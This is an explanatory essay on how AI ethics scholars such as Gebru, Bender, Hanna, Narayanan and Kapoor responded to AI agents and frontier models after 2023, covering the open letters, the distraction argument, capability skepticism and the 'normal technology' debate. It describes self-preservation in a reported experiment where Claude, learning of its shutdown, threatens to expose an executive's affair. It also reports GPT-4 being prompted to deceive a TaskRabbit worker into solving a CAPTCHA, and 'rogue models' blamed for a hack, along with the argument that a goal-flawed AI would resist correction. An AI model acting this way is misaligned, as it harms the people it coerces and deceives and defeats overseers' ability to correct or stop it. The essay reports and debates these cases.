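# How AI ethics scholars responded to AI agents and frontier models after 2023

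## Who AI ethics scholars are and what they disputed in 2023

AI ethics is the study of how automated systems affect people and who holds power over those systems. Its scholars come from computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences, and many became known for studying software that scores and sorts people, such as programs that help decide who gets a loan, parole or a visit from a social worker. In 2023, when technology executives and famous computer scientists began to warn in public that AI might wipe out humanity, many of these scholars objected that the warnings drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Over the next three years, companies turned chatbots into agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. Some of the scholars began to study agents, some revised their view of what AI could do, and others held that the companies were still overselling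 it.

### Origins and usual questions

The field grew out of studies of biased algorithms. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes an American health system that used an algorithm to steer care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm estimated need from past spending, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it underestimated how much care they needed. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used AI risk profiles to look for fraud. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments.

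Scholars in the field ask much the same questions about any such case: whom the system harmed, whether institutions had treated those people badly before, who chose to use it, and who answers for the result, whether the agency, the vendor, or the official who followed the score. The organizers of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the field's largest research venue, add the prior question of whether anyone should hand such decisions to a computer at all. They describe their subject as "socio-technical systems", meaning a technology together with the people, organizations and rules around it.

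FAccT began as a series of workshops on machine learning. The organizers held the first full conference at New York University in February 2018 and gave one of its two best-paper prizes to a study of a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a statistical model helped staff screen reports of maltreatment. The other main venue, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), also began in 2018. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) counted 1,775 papers in the two conferences' proceedings up to July 2025.

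### How AI safety research differs

AI safety research is work on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially with highly capable systems. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, lists engineered pandemics among the dangers. Loss of control is the more distinctive worry. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Designers struggle to specify everything they want, and a capable system with a flawed goal would have reason to resist correction, since it cannot reach its goal once someone has switched it off. Safety researchers therefore ask what a system could do, whether it pursues what its designers intended, and whether people could still stop it. Much of this work anticipates harms, while AI ethics mostly documents them. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind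 the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers also tend to blame failures on a badly specified objective, while ethics scholars blame institutions that reproduce old injustices in new software. The health care algorithm fits both descriptions, because its designers chose the wrong target, and the target was wrong because of how American medicine had treated Black patients. The labels are rough, since many moral philosophers work on safety and a biased algorithm is also unsafe for the people it wrongs.

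### The open letters of 2023

The dispute began in late March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest language model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually collected 31,810 signatures. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also called for independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media, and liability for harm.

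The drafters cited a list of research to support their claim that AI "with human-competitive intelligence" posed profound risks. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 FAccT paper, was first on the list. It had argued that language models string together likely sequences of words without any grasp of meaning. That made it an odd choice of support, and its authors did not want to be associated with the campaign.

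Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, answered on March 31. They agreed with the call for watermarks, which they had made themselves, but rejected most of the rest as "fearmongering and AI hype", which they traced to longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores what deployed systems do to people now. The current harms they named were the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies that build the software to the software itself. They wanted the law to make those companies disclose their training data and to hold them accountable for their products' outputs, and they wanted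 migrants, artists and gig workers to have a say.

They went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since its drafters asked about propaganda and lost jobs and proposed liability. The drafters left out the people in Gebru and Bender's account, such as the workers who filter disturbing output and the artists whose pictures went into the training data. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, made the point more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, where she called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

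Two months later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" and ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center wrote in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that the world also had to deal with harms people already felt, but the statement contains nothing about them.

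Lazar, a philosopher, and the computing researchers Howard and Narayanan replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They took a different line from Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, accepting that 2023 had brought a leap in capabilities and that this perhaps made a rogue AI more likely. But they disputed the priority given to that risk. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage sooner, and that the executives who had signed were the people best placed to use AI to gather power and wealth. If the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should be shutting down data centers, and if they thought that the danger depended on some unforeseen scientific advance, they should give more weight to closer risks.

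The dilemma leaves out a middle position. Brauner and Chan argued in August that people should expect the danger within twenty years and that governments need most of that time to prepare. Also, if only one company closes its data centers, that does not stop its competitors.

In June, at its annual meeting in Chicago, FAccT issued its own statement. The signatories, eventually more than 250, wrote that their research had long anticipated harms from AI "of all levels of complexity and capability", and that policymakers already had tools to use. Gebru and Narayanan signed, as did David Krueger and Andrew Critch, who both work on extinction risk. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed both this statement and the one on extinction, and so did Alan Chan, who had helped collect signatures for the extinction statement. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new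 statement* reported that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who also signed, shared a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserved urgent attention. The camps overlapped more than their angriest exchanges suggested, although researchers in each mostly wrote papers with their own side.

### The distraction argument

Most of these replies made what is now called the distraction argument, which holds that talk of a future catastrophe uses up some of the limited money, talent, news coverage and lawmakers' time, leaving less help for the people AI harms today. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter wrote in May 2023 that dwelling on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet" that AI affects now. Roytburg and Miller call the feared result "deferred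 justice", meaning that equity is put off until somebody has dealt with the speculative dangers.

Other critics argued that warnings about an AI doomsday benefit the technology industry. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from June 2023, argued that the picture of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to own it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also argued that this picture lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute in New York, told Nature that the industry's letters were drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert.

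These arguments don't depend on a low opinion of AI's abilities. Gebru and Bender did think those abilities were exaggerated, but Lazar and his co-authors did not base their argument on that. A critic could believe every forecast of powerful AI and still think the money should be spent elsewhere.

The safety side first answered that nobody has to choose between addressing present and future harms. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the two "are not mutually exclusive challenges" and pointed to their own support for the European Union's AI Act. Brauner and Chan made the fullest case. They argued that both kinds of harm arise because engineers do not know how to make AI reliably do what they intend, and because competition rewards companies for releasing it before they have checked it, so the remedies overlap. They proposed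 public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and a shift of spending from making systems smarter to making them safer and studying their social effects. They conceded that work on present harms and work on future harms sometimes diverge. This probably matters to any funder, who must still decide how to divide money between them.

Safety researchers and engineers had their own complaint, that a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right but too vague for the person training a model to act on. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

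Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this distraction happens in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which stayed higher than concern about existential risk throughout. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but this result was at the edge of statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third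 experiment.

That is good evidence against the argument as a claim about public opinion, but not as a claim about institutions, because people reading five headlines are not allocating research budgets. Swoboda and colleagues examined the institutional claim and judged it largely unsupported. They thought ChatGPT explained the surge in investment more simply than talk of doom did, and noted that California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accepted that some trade-offs could occur. Their evidence that AI ethics was not neglected includes search trends and continued funding for its organizations. This evidence is thin, because a field can keep its funding and still lose its share of a growing total. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the effects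 on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

The suspicion about motives has also lasted. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw the post as either a blunder or calculated marketing.

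### From chatbots to agents

The typical chatbot of early 2023 waited for a message, wrote a reply and stopped. A language model produces only text, so developers who want it to act must wrap it in a program that treats some of the text as commands. To find a cheap train ticket, for example, the model writes a request to search the timetable, the program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. The loop continues until the model writes that the job is done. Hobbyists built such loops in 2023, but the models tended to lose track of the task after a few steps. Developers then trained models on longer tasks, rewarding them when the finished work passed a check, and connected them to web browsers, files and code. By 2026 people could leave a model to work on a job unsupervised for hours.

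An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools with limited supervision. Calling a system an agent does not imply that it is conscious or has intentions. An AI assistant is an agent that plans and acts on behalf of a particular user, such as one that buys a ticket for someone. An agent that monitors a company's network for intruders is not an assistant. The shift from chatbots to agents matters a good deal for the field's older questions, because a chatbot does most of its harm when people believe what it writes, whereas an agent can spend money before anyone reads its output.

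A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable available at the time. GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but no longer is. A frontier evaluation tests whether such a model has abilities or tendencies that could cause severe harm. The Future of Life Institute cited an early example from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4. Testers had found that they could prompt the model into tricking a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs, into solving a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

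### Changes of subject, belief and alliance

When a scholar known for work on biased algorithms publishes a paper about agents, it is tempting to conclude that she has come round to the safety researchers' view. She may only have changed her subject. A change of belief, meaning a new view of what AI can do, is a separate matter, and so is a change of alliance, meaning a decision to work with former opponents. Three invented scholars show how far apart these can be:

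- **Subject:** An auditor of credit scores starts studying shopping agents, still thinks they barely work, and still avoids safety conferences.
- **Belief:** A specialist in welfare software decides that AI could do most of a caseworker's job, and goes on studying welfare software with the same colleagues.
- **Alliance:** A critic who regards language models as glorified autocomplete drafts an audit law with a researcher who fears extinction.

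The evidence for each also differs. Titles of conference papers show what scholars study, and lists of co-authors and signatories show whom they will work with. Neither shows much about what scholars believe AI can do. To learn that, one has to read what they wrote before and after.

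## Scholars who remain skeptical of AI capabilities

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna are the best-known AI ethics scholars whose opinion of the technology has not risen since 2023. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Hanna, a sociologist, directs research. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. She and Hanna host a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, and wrote *The AI Con* (2025), which argues that "artificial intelligence" is a sales term for a jumble of technologies. The book gives readers questions to ask about any product, such as what exactly it automates and how it was tested. All three scholars now discuss agents, but their beliefs have not changed, and an alliance with safety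 researchers looks unlikely. In the notes to their podcast episode *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), Bender and Hanna complained that leading Democrats were courting "AI safety" "grifters".

Their case contains four claims that admirers and opponents alike tend to run together:

- Language models do not understand what they write.
- Deployed systems often fail at the job their makers advertise.
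- Claims of great power serve the companies that make them.
- Talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, helps those companies capture their regulators.

Capability skepticism is the view that AI systems do much less, or do it less reliably, than their makers claim. Of the criticisms these scholars make, only the claim that AI systems fail strictly fits this definition. That claim would be mostly wrong if AI turned out to be very capable, but most of their other criticisms would still hold.

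### Whether language models understand

Bender set out her argument in 2020 with the linguist Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU*. They defined meaning as a link between words and something outside language, such as an object or what a speaker intends. They argued that a model that learns only from text sees the words and cannot work out what they are linked to. To illustrate this, they imagined two people stranded on separate islands who chat over an undersea telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It manages the small talk, but when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

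The story combines a definition, that producing the right words does not amount to understanding, with a prediction, that a system without understanding will fail when the task is new enough. Better systems can refute only the prediction, because the definition does not depend on what a system can do.

In 2026 Bender mostly argued from definition. She and Nanna Inie wrote in Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* that even "the most flawless execution" of a task we associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. No model's performance could refute this claim, so it tells readers little about whether a model could do their job or break into their bank. Bender's original argument with Koller is also narrower in scope, since they allowed that a system with more than text to learn from might pick up some meaning. Developers now train models on pictures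 as well.

Bender and Inie argued that words such as "reasoning" and "hallucinating" lead people to expect too much of a product and to forget that a company is responsible for its output. This argument would apply equally to a product that worked very well.

The skeptics' claim is most useful when people infer minds from text, as many did with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened early in 2026. The agents there appeared to found a religion called "Crustafarianism" and discuss the end of the "age of humans". Elon Musk saw the "very early stages of singularity", the supposed point at which machines escape human control. *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*, by Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026), gave a more ordinary explanation. Developers had trained the models on Reddit, among other sources, so a model given text resembling a Reddit thread produced text resembling Reddit replies.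 One person could register many agents, and people could post while posing as agents, so the site's figure of 1.5 million agent users meant little. I think most readers would now agree that the paper was right about Moltbook, and its explanation did not depend on a theory of meaning.

### Whether deployed systems do their job

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, which Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst presented at FAccT in 2022, makes the fullest case that many AI products do not work. They argued that lawmakers, journalists and even ethicists usually assume that a system works and then ask whether its use is fair. One of their examples was MIDAS, software with which Michigan falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. A rule requiring such software to be equally accurate for Black and white claimants would assume that it was accurate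 for at least some of them. Assuming that a system works also leads officials to weigh real harms against a benefit that may not exist.

Raji and her co-authors sorted the failures they found into four groups:

| Kind of failure | Example | Would more capable AI fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Software that claims to detect criminals from their faces | No, because a face does not contain the information |
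| Engineering failure | A model built on poor data or for the wrong target | Often, if someone also chooses the right target |
| Failure after release | A system that meets conditions its makers never tested | Partly, because new conditions keep arising |
| Misleading claims | A vendor that overstates what its product does | No, because the fault lies with the vendor |

These scholars wanted governments to treat faulty AI like any other faulty product, through consumer protection and product liability law. They also wanted whoever sells or adopts a system to show that it works before anyone debates how to use it ethically. This is the most durable part of the skeptics' case, because people can agree that buyers should ask for evidence about a particular product without believing that AI in general is weak.

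The same argument applies to agents. A company may promise to have a person approve an agent's purchases and to log them, and a regulator may check both promises without asking whether the agent buys the right things. Agents can also be harder to test than MIDAS, which had one job and made accusations that an auditor could compare with the facts. When developers sell an agent as able to do almost anything, there is no single job to test, so buyers and regulators fall back on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scores.

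Hanna criticized those benchmarks in May 2026 in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), an episode the hosts recorded with Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University. She focused on SWE-bench, which measures how well a model fixes real software faults. Anthropic's Claude 2 had solved about 2 percent of its problems in late 2023, and Claude Mythos Preview later solved 93.9 percent. Bender and Hanna did not dispute the scores. But Hanna denied that the test had construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, because fixing a fault on a list is only part of a programmer's work. Bender added that the answers might have been in the models' training data, which companies do not disclose.

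Gebru made a similar complaint in *Timnit Gebru*, a Scientific American interview (Satyanarayana, 2026). She called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and mentioned testing on training data as an example of poor basic practice. Such contamination is a good reason to distrust a score on a public test, but it cannot explain success on a problem that nobody had solved before, such as the open questions in mathematics that AI settled in 2026.

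On their podcast, Bender and Hanna focus on workplaces. The show's listings for May to October 2026 include episodes on the use of language models in emergency care, claims about programmers' productivity, and employers who credit AI for layoffs. They discussed Seattle's use of AI to sort 911 medical calls and a report that Amazon had found AI was causing runaway spending on its technology projects. These episodes show that failures continue but not how common they are, since the hosts of a show about AI hype have no reason to cover deployments that went well.

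### What they say about agents

The May episode was a response to a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted. One panelist, David Krueger, who had signed FAccT's 2023 statement, explained that the worry about losing control was about autonomous agents rather than chatbots. Bender replied that an agent was one of those "synthetic text extruding machines that you hooked up to other software", so that "random actions" happen in the world. Three months earlier, she and her colleagues had described agents more soberly as engineering pipelines in which a language model's output can start other programs on a user's computer.

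That sober description is accurate, and it implies no limit on what an agent can do. Bender's version is a claim about ability because it includes the word "random". An agent that repairs a program until the tests pass is not acting at random, whether or not it understands what it is doing.

Bender's answer to the blackmail story has much the same problem. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the panel about an experiment in which a model read company emails showing that an executive was going to shut it down and was having an affair. The model then wrote him an email threatening to reveal the affair. Bender called this "interactive fiction" with Anthropic's model Claude, which had output a sequence of words resembling that story. She had a point, because the experimenters had invented the company and the affair. But if an agent with access to a real mailbox produces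 the same words, a real executive gets the email. A reader who agrees with Bender that the model has no intentions can still want to know how often this would happen.

Hanna's objection, which I find much stronger, was about responsibility. She argued that whoever connects an agent to a hospital's records or a power company's controls has made a decision, and that talk of autonomous machines moves attention away from the people in government and business who make such decisions. Maréchal compared AI with nuclear weapons, since nobody talks about a bomb as though it chose its own target. Neither argument depends on agents being weak. But Krueger's question remains open, because knowing who is to blame for an agent does not guarantee that anyone can still stop it.

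The three also disagreed with Krueger about where AI is heading. He expected superintelligence in perhaps five years and would be surprised if it took twenty. Bender joked that she would be surprised too, "'cause I think it's never gonna happen!" When Krueger said that leading companies used AI to write almost all of their code and were trying to automate research, Hanna called it "bullshit" and asked what automating research even meant. Her question was fair, but Krueger was broadly right about the code.

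The hosts kept the same approach after events later in the year. In August, OpenAI announced that its products had caused a "cyber incident", a hack that the Wall Street Journal described as the work of rogue models. The hosts then devoted an episode to rejecting chief executive Sam Altman's claim that the singularity had arrived. One can reject that claim and still take the hack seriously, because an agent does not have to be superintelligent to break into a computer.

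### Who gains from claims of great power

In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that John McCarthy and his colleagues chose the field's name in the 1950s as marketing for a summer project at Dartmouth College. In her account, the name tied together problems that had little in common, appealed to a funder, and set the group apart from Norbert Wiener's rival work on cybernetics. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she told National Geographic that when companies now say AI, they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

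Gebru is skeptical of warnings of doom as well as promises. She told Duran (2026) in a November podcast interview, *The REAL danger of AI*, that "magical machine gods don't exist" and that the people who keep warning about them are often the ones funding them, naming Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. She thinks the warnings are a coded way of saying that the machine will bring utopia if the right people control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether the real existential risk was climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

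The argument from companies' incentives doesn't show that AI is weak, since a company with a powerful product also has every reason to advertise it. Drug companies profit from saying that their vaccines work, and the vaccines often do work, so one has to look at the trials. Gebru's version is also hard to test, because it would fit whether or not the companies went public. She suggested that executives were playing up the danger ahead of stock market listings at OpenAI and Anthropic and to win defense contracts, and then that they were using the danger as an excuse not to list.

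### Regulatory capture

Gebru thinks that talk of superintelligence produces regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she described executives who market "faulty, unreliable systems" as "all-knowing" and lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws".

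The argument is roughly that once lawmakers believe AI is unlike anything before it, they begin to see ordinary law on defective products, fraud or discrimination as obsolete. They decide they need new rules and ask the AI companies what those rules should be, since the companies seem to be the only ones who understand the technology. The companies then propose standards that they can easily meet, or that only they can afford.

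She had a good example from two days before the interview, when President Trump and executives including Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Bender and Hanna look for cases in which officials use existing laws. In July they shared as good news that Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and wanted to hold Altman personally liable.

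Yet warnings about superintelligence also lead to proposals that companies dislike. Sanders told his panel that governments should have paused AI development and negotiated an international treaty, measures far stricter than self-regulation. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor later vetoed, while many people who feared losing control of AI supported it. The capture argument is strongest against the executives and weak against campaigners who want to stop them from building superintelligence. Gebru, Bender and Hanna tend to treat the two groups as one.

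AI's capabilities matter more for choosing a remedy than for diagnosing the problem. A company could capture its regulator however well its product works. But liability law mostly applies after someone has been hurt, and it depends on the defendant being able to pay. Liability is adequate for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. If a system could help somebody start a pandemic, a lawsuit afterward would do little good, and the case for requiring permission in advance would be much stronger.

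### The ideologies behind artificial general intelligence

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have also asked why anyone set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most things a person can. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) they attributed the goal to a cluster of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these movements inherited from twentieth-century eugenics the ambition to improve the human stock and a habit of ranking people by intelligence, and that their adherents use a promised utopia to excuse harm done now. Bender and Hanna (2025) used the term in *AGI* to dismiss AI 2027, a detailed scenario of runaway AI progress, as resting on "TESCREAL nonsense". James Hughes, a sociologist and longtime transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had answered an earlier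 version of the critique in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They objected that the critique turned quarreling movements into a conspiracy and left out the socialists and feminists who had also hoped to improve human life through technology. I think their reply succeeds against the idea of a single bundle, since effective altruists and the builders of AGI often take opposite sides on legislation. A forecast's origins also don't determine whether it will come true. But the reply does less to answer the paper's engineering argument, that nobody can properly test a system whose makers will not say what it is for.

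### Why better AI would not win them over

Several of the skeptics' objections are unrelated to performance. In the February 2026 lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender spoke about environmental damage, exploitative labor and "ghost work", the badly paid human work behind systems that appear automatic. Gebru argued in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that the internet, from which companies take their training data, "represents hegemonic views" and that even Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male". She would consider it worse if a model learned those views perfectly.

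That interview marked her book of the same name, subtitled *The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*. Gebru calls it "a memoir & manifesto" for technology that serves communities. She told Satyanarayana that computer science first attracted her as a puzzle in which the clever solution used the least time and memory. The industry now asks what it could do with unlimited data and chips, which bores her. Her favorite counterexample is Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that makes tools for reviving languages and runs them on its own computer cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. The company has a defined purpose and answers to the people who speak the language, so it would meet most of the criteria that Gebru and Raji's group would set.

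Bender has moved toward refusing AI outright. In August 2026 she promoted a newsletter on how to leave the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for "firm 'AI' resistance" (Bender, 2026). In a thread on the problems with that middle ground, she used the word "wishcasting" for people who cite scientific results from outside their own field, usually from press coverage, as a reason to accept AI. She also criticized people who admit that the tools are dangerous in general but trust themselves to use them carefully, and asked how they know they are not losing their own skills.

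The warning about press coverage is sensible advice for outsiders, but it doesn't apply to a mathematician who has checked a proof in her own specialty. When OpenAI announced mathematical results that summer, Bender and Hanna pointed listeners to accusations of research misconduct and to a mathematician's complaint that the company was trying to take credit for his work. Those may be serious wrongs, but a proof can be correct even if the wrong person gets the credit.

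Opponents have started calling this skepticism denial. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (January 2026), Bender replied that the label dismisses critics as frightened, ill-informed or wishful when they are fighting a project they reject. A month later, in *The left is missing out on AI* (2026), Kagan-Kans argued more broadly that the political left had persuaded itself that AI was "something to hate, to mock, and to ignore" and had ceded the debate about AI's future to the right.

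Bender is right that refusing a technology is different from misjudging it, since people can boycott a company whose products work well. But she and Hanna usually combine their refusal of AI with a low estimate of its capabilities, and someone who accepts both may prepare for the wrong problem. A union that expects AI to fail at its members' jobs will bargain over who has to clean up the mistakes, while one that expects AI to succeed will bargain over who keeps a job and who gets the money saved.

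## The view that AI is transformative but slow to change society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, share the skeptics' distrust of vendors but expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did. They think its effects will take decades to arrive, because hospitals, courts and companies change slowly however fast the models improve. Between 2024 and 2026 they moved from exposing products that fail to testing whether AI could automate its own development. This was mostly a change in what they studied, and they have not said that they changed their minds.

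### From snake oil to normal technology

The two became widely known for their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. The title refers to AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised", a definition that Watters (2026) quotes in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. They applied the label only to some AI, and argued that the term "AI" covers so many different products that most people cannot tell the working ones from the frauds.

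*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, considers what would happen if AI did work. It argues that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, so it can transform society and still be a tool that people control. The paper presents this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it. It rejects the picture of AI as something like a new species, whether benevolent or murderous. It also argues that superintelligence is incoherent as people usually conceive of it, and that keeping control of AI would require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

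The book and the essay are compatible, since a company can sell a worthless program for predicting crime in the same year that language models change how people write software. But the essay credited AI with much more than the book's title had suggested, and its authors have repeatedly had to explain since then that they are not AI skeptics.

### Why adoption would take decades

The essay separates invention, innovation and adoption, which news about AI tends to treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is the process by which people and organizations start to use the product. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, later split adoption in two, because a worker can learn a new tool long before her employer or the legislature changes its rules.

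Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals an agent that watches patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and orders tests and antibiotics. First, a laboratory trains a model that reads medical records better than the previous one did, which may take months. To turn the model into a product, the company must then connect it to each hospital's records and prescribing software, and find out how the agent behaves with patients unlike those in its tests. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's cautionary example of a sepsis predictor from Epic, a maker of medical record software. The predictor seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

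If the product works, a few wards try it, and their nurses learn which alerts to believe. The institutions still have to adapt, and a better model does little to speed up their decisions. The hospital decides who may overrule the agent, insurers decide who pays when it orders the wrong drug, and regulators decide what evidence they want before it may order any drug.

This view draws on the history of technology. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, described how factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took them about forty years to work out that electricity could carry power to any spot on the floor, which let them rearrange the factory around an assembly line. That also meant new ways of training and hiring, and new labor laws. He thinks this kind of reorganization has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering,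 where workers took up agents early. His team also measured agents' performance and found that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy.

The number of people who have tried AI can therefore be a misleading guide to how much they use it. The 2025 essay cited a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor later added that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day.

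### Whether AI could remove the bottlenecks

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were focusing on the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI spreads. It gave the example of doctors, who typed treatment plans into ChatGPT rather than waiting for their hospitals to buy a better sepsis predictor. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two figures almost certainly measure different things.

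A doctor can start consulting a chatbot right away because she still signs the prescription herself. An agent that prescribes without a doctor's signature can't be adopted as quickly. The AI Futures Project therefore seems to be right that AI advice can spread fast, though Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right that autonomous AI will take longer.

They also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the world. The essay's example was the self-driving car, which took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could put more cars on the road and collect data. The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the delay comes from how much data current AI needs, and future systems may need much less. That would speed up learning, but a hospital would still have to check whether an agent had learned the right thing. An agent that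 could learn about sepsis from ten patients would still need a trial with far more.

Evidence that hospitals adopt AI slowly has little bearing on the scenario the AI Futures Project expects, in which the acceleration starts inside AI companies. These companies face little regulation, know how to use their own products, and want AI to take over their research. If this led to superintelligence, the superintelligence could help clear obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

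Other critics accept that adoption will be slow but still object to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. It also argues that AI does the thinking that earlier inventions only helped people do. In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

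This disagreement is partly about a label. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology", and that they never meant "mundane" or "predictable". They agree that AI's social effects are hard to foresee, and cite the delusions that some people developed while talking to flattering chatbots. But they also use the comparison with electricity to support their forecast that AI will take decades to transform society, and that argument depends heavily on the choice of precedent. The history of earlier technologies is a poor guide if AI differs from them in ways that affect the pace of change.

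### A new name and some common ground

In September 2025 the pair renamed their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. It had previously shared the book's title. They called this "a shift in focus" from AI's present effects to its medium-term future and announced a second book, but they did not change their causal argument.

They did admit one mistake. Many people felt that AI was arriving faster than earlier technologies, and they had dismissed this feeling as a cognitive bias. They now thought the feeling had a real cause, because a company can release a new ability to everybody at once, and people must keep deciding whether to use it. Even so, they believed this had made actual adoption only slightly faster.

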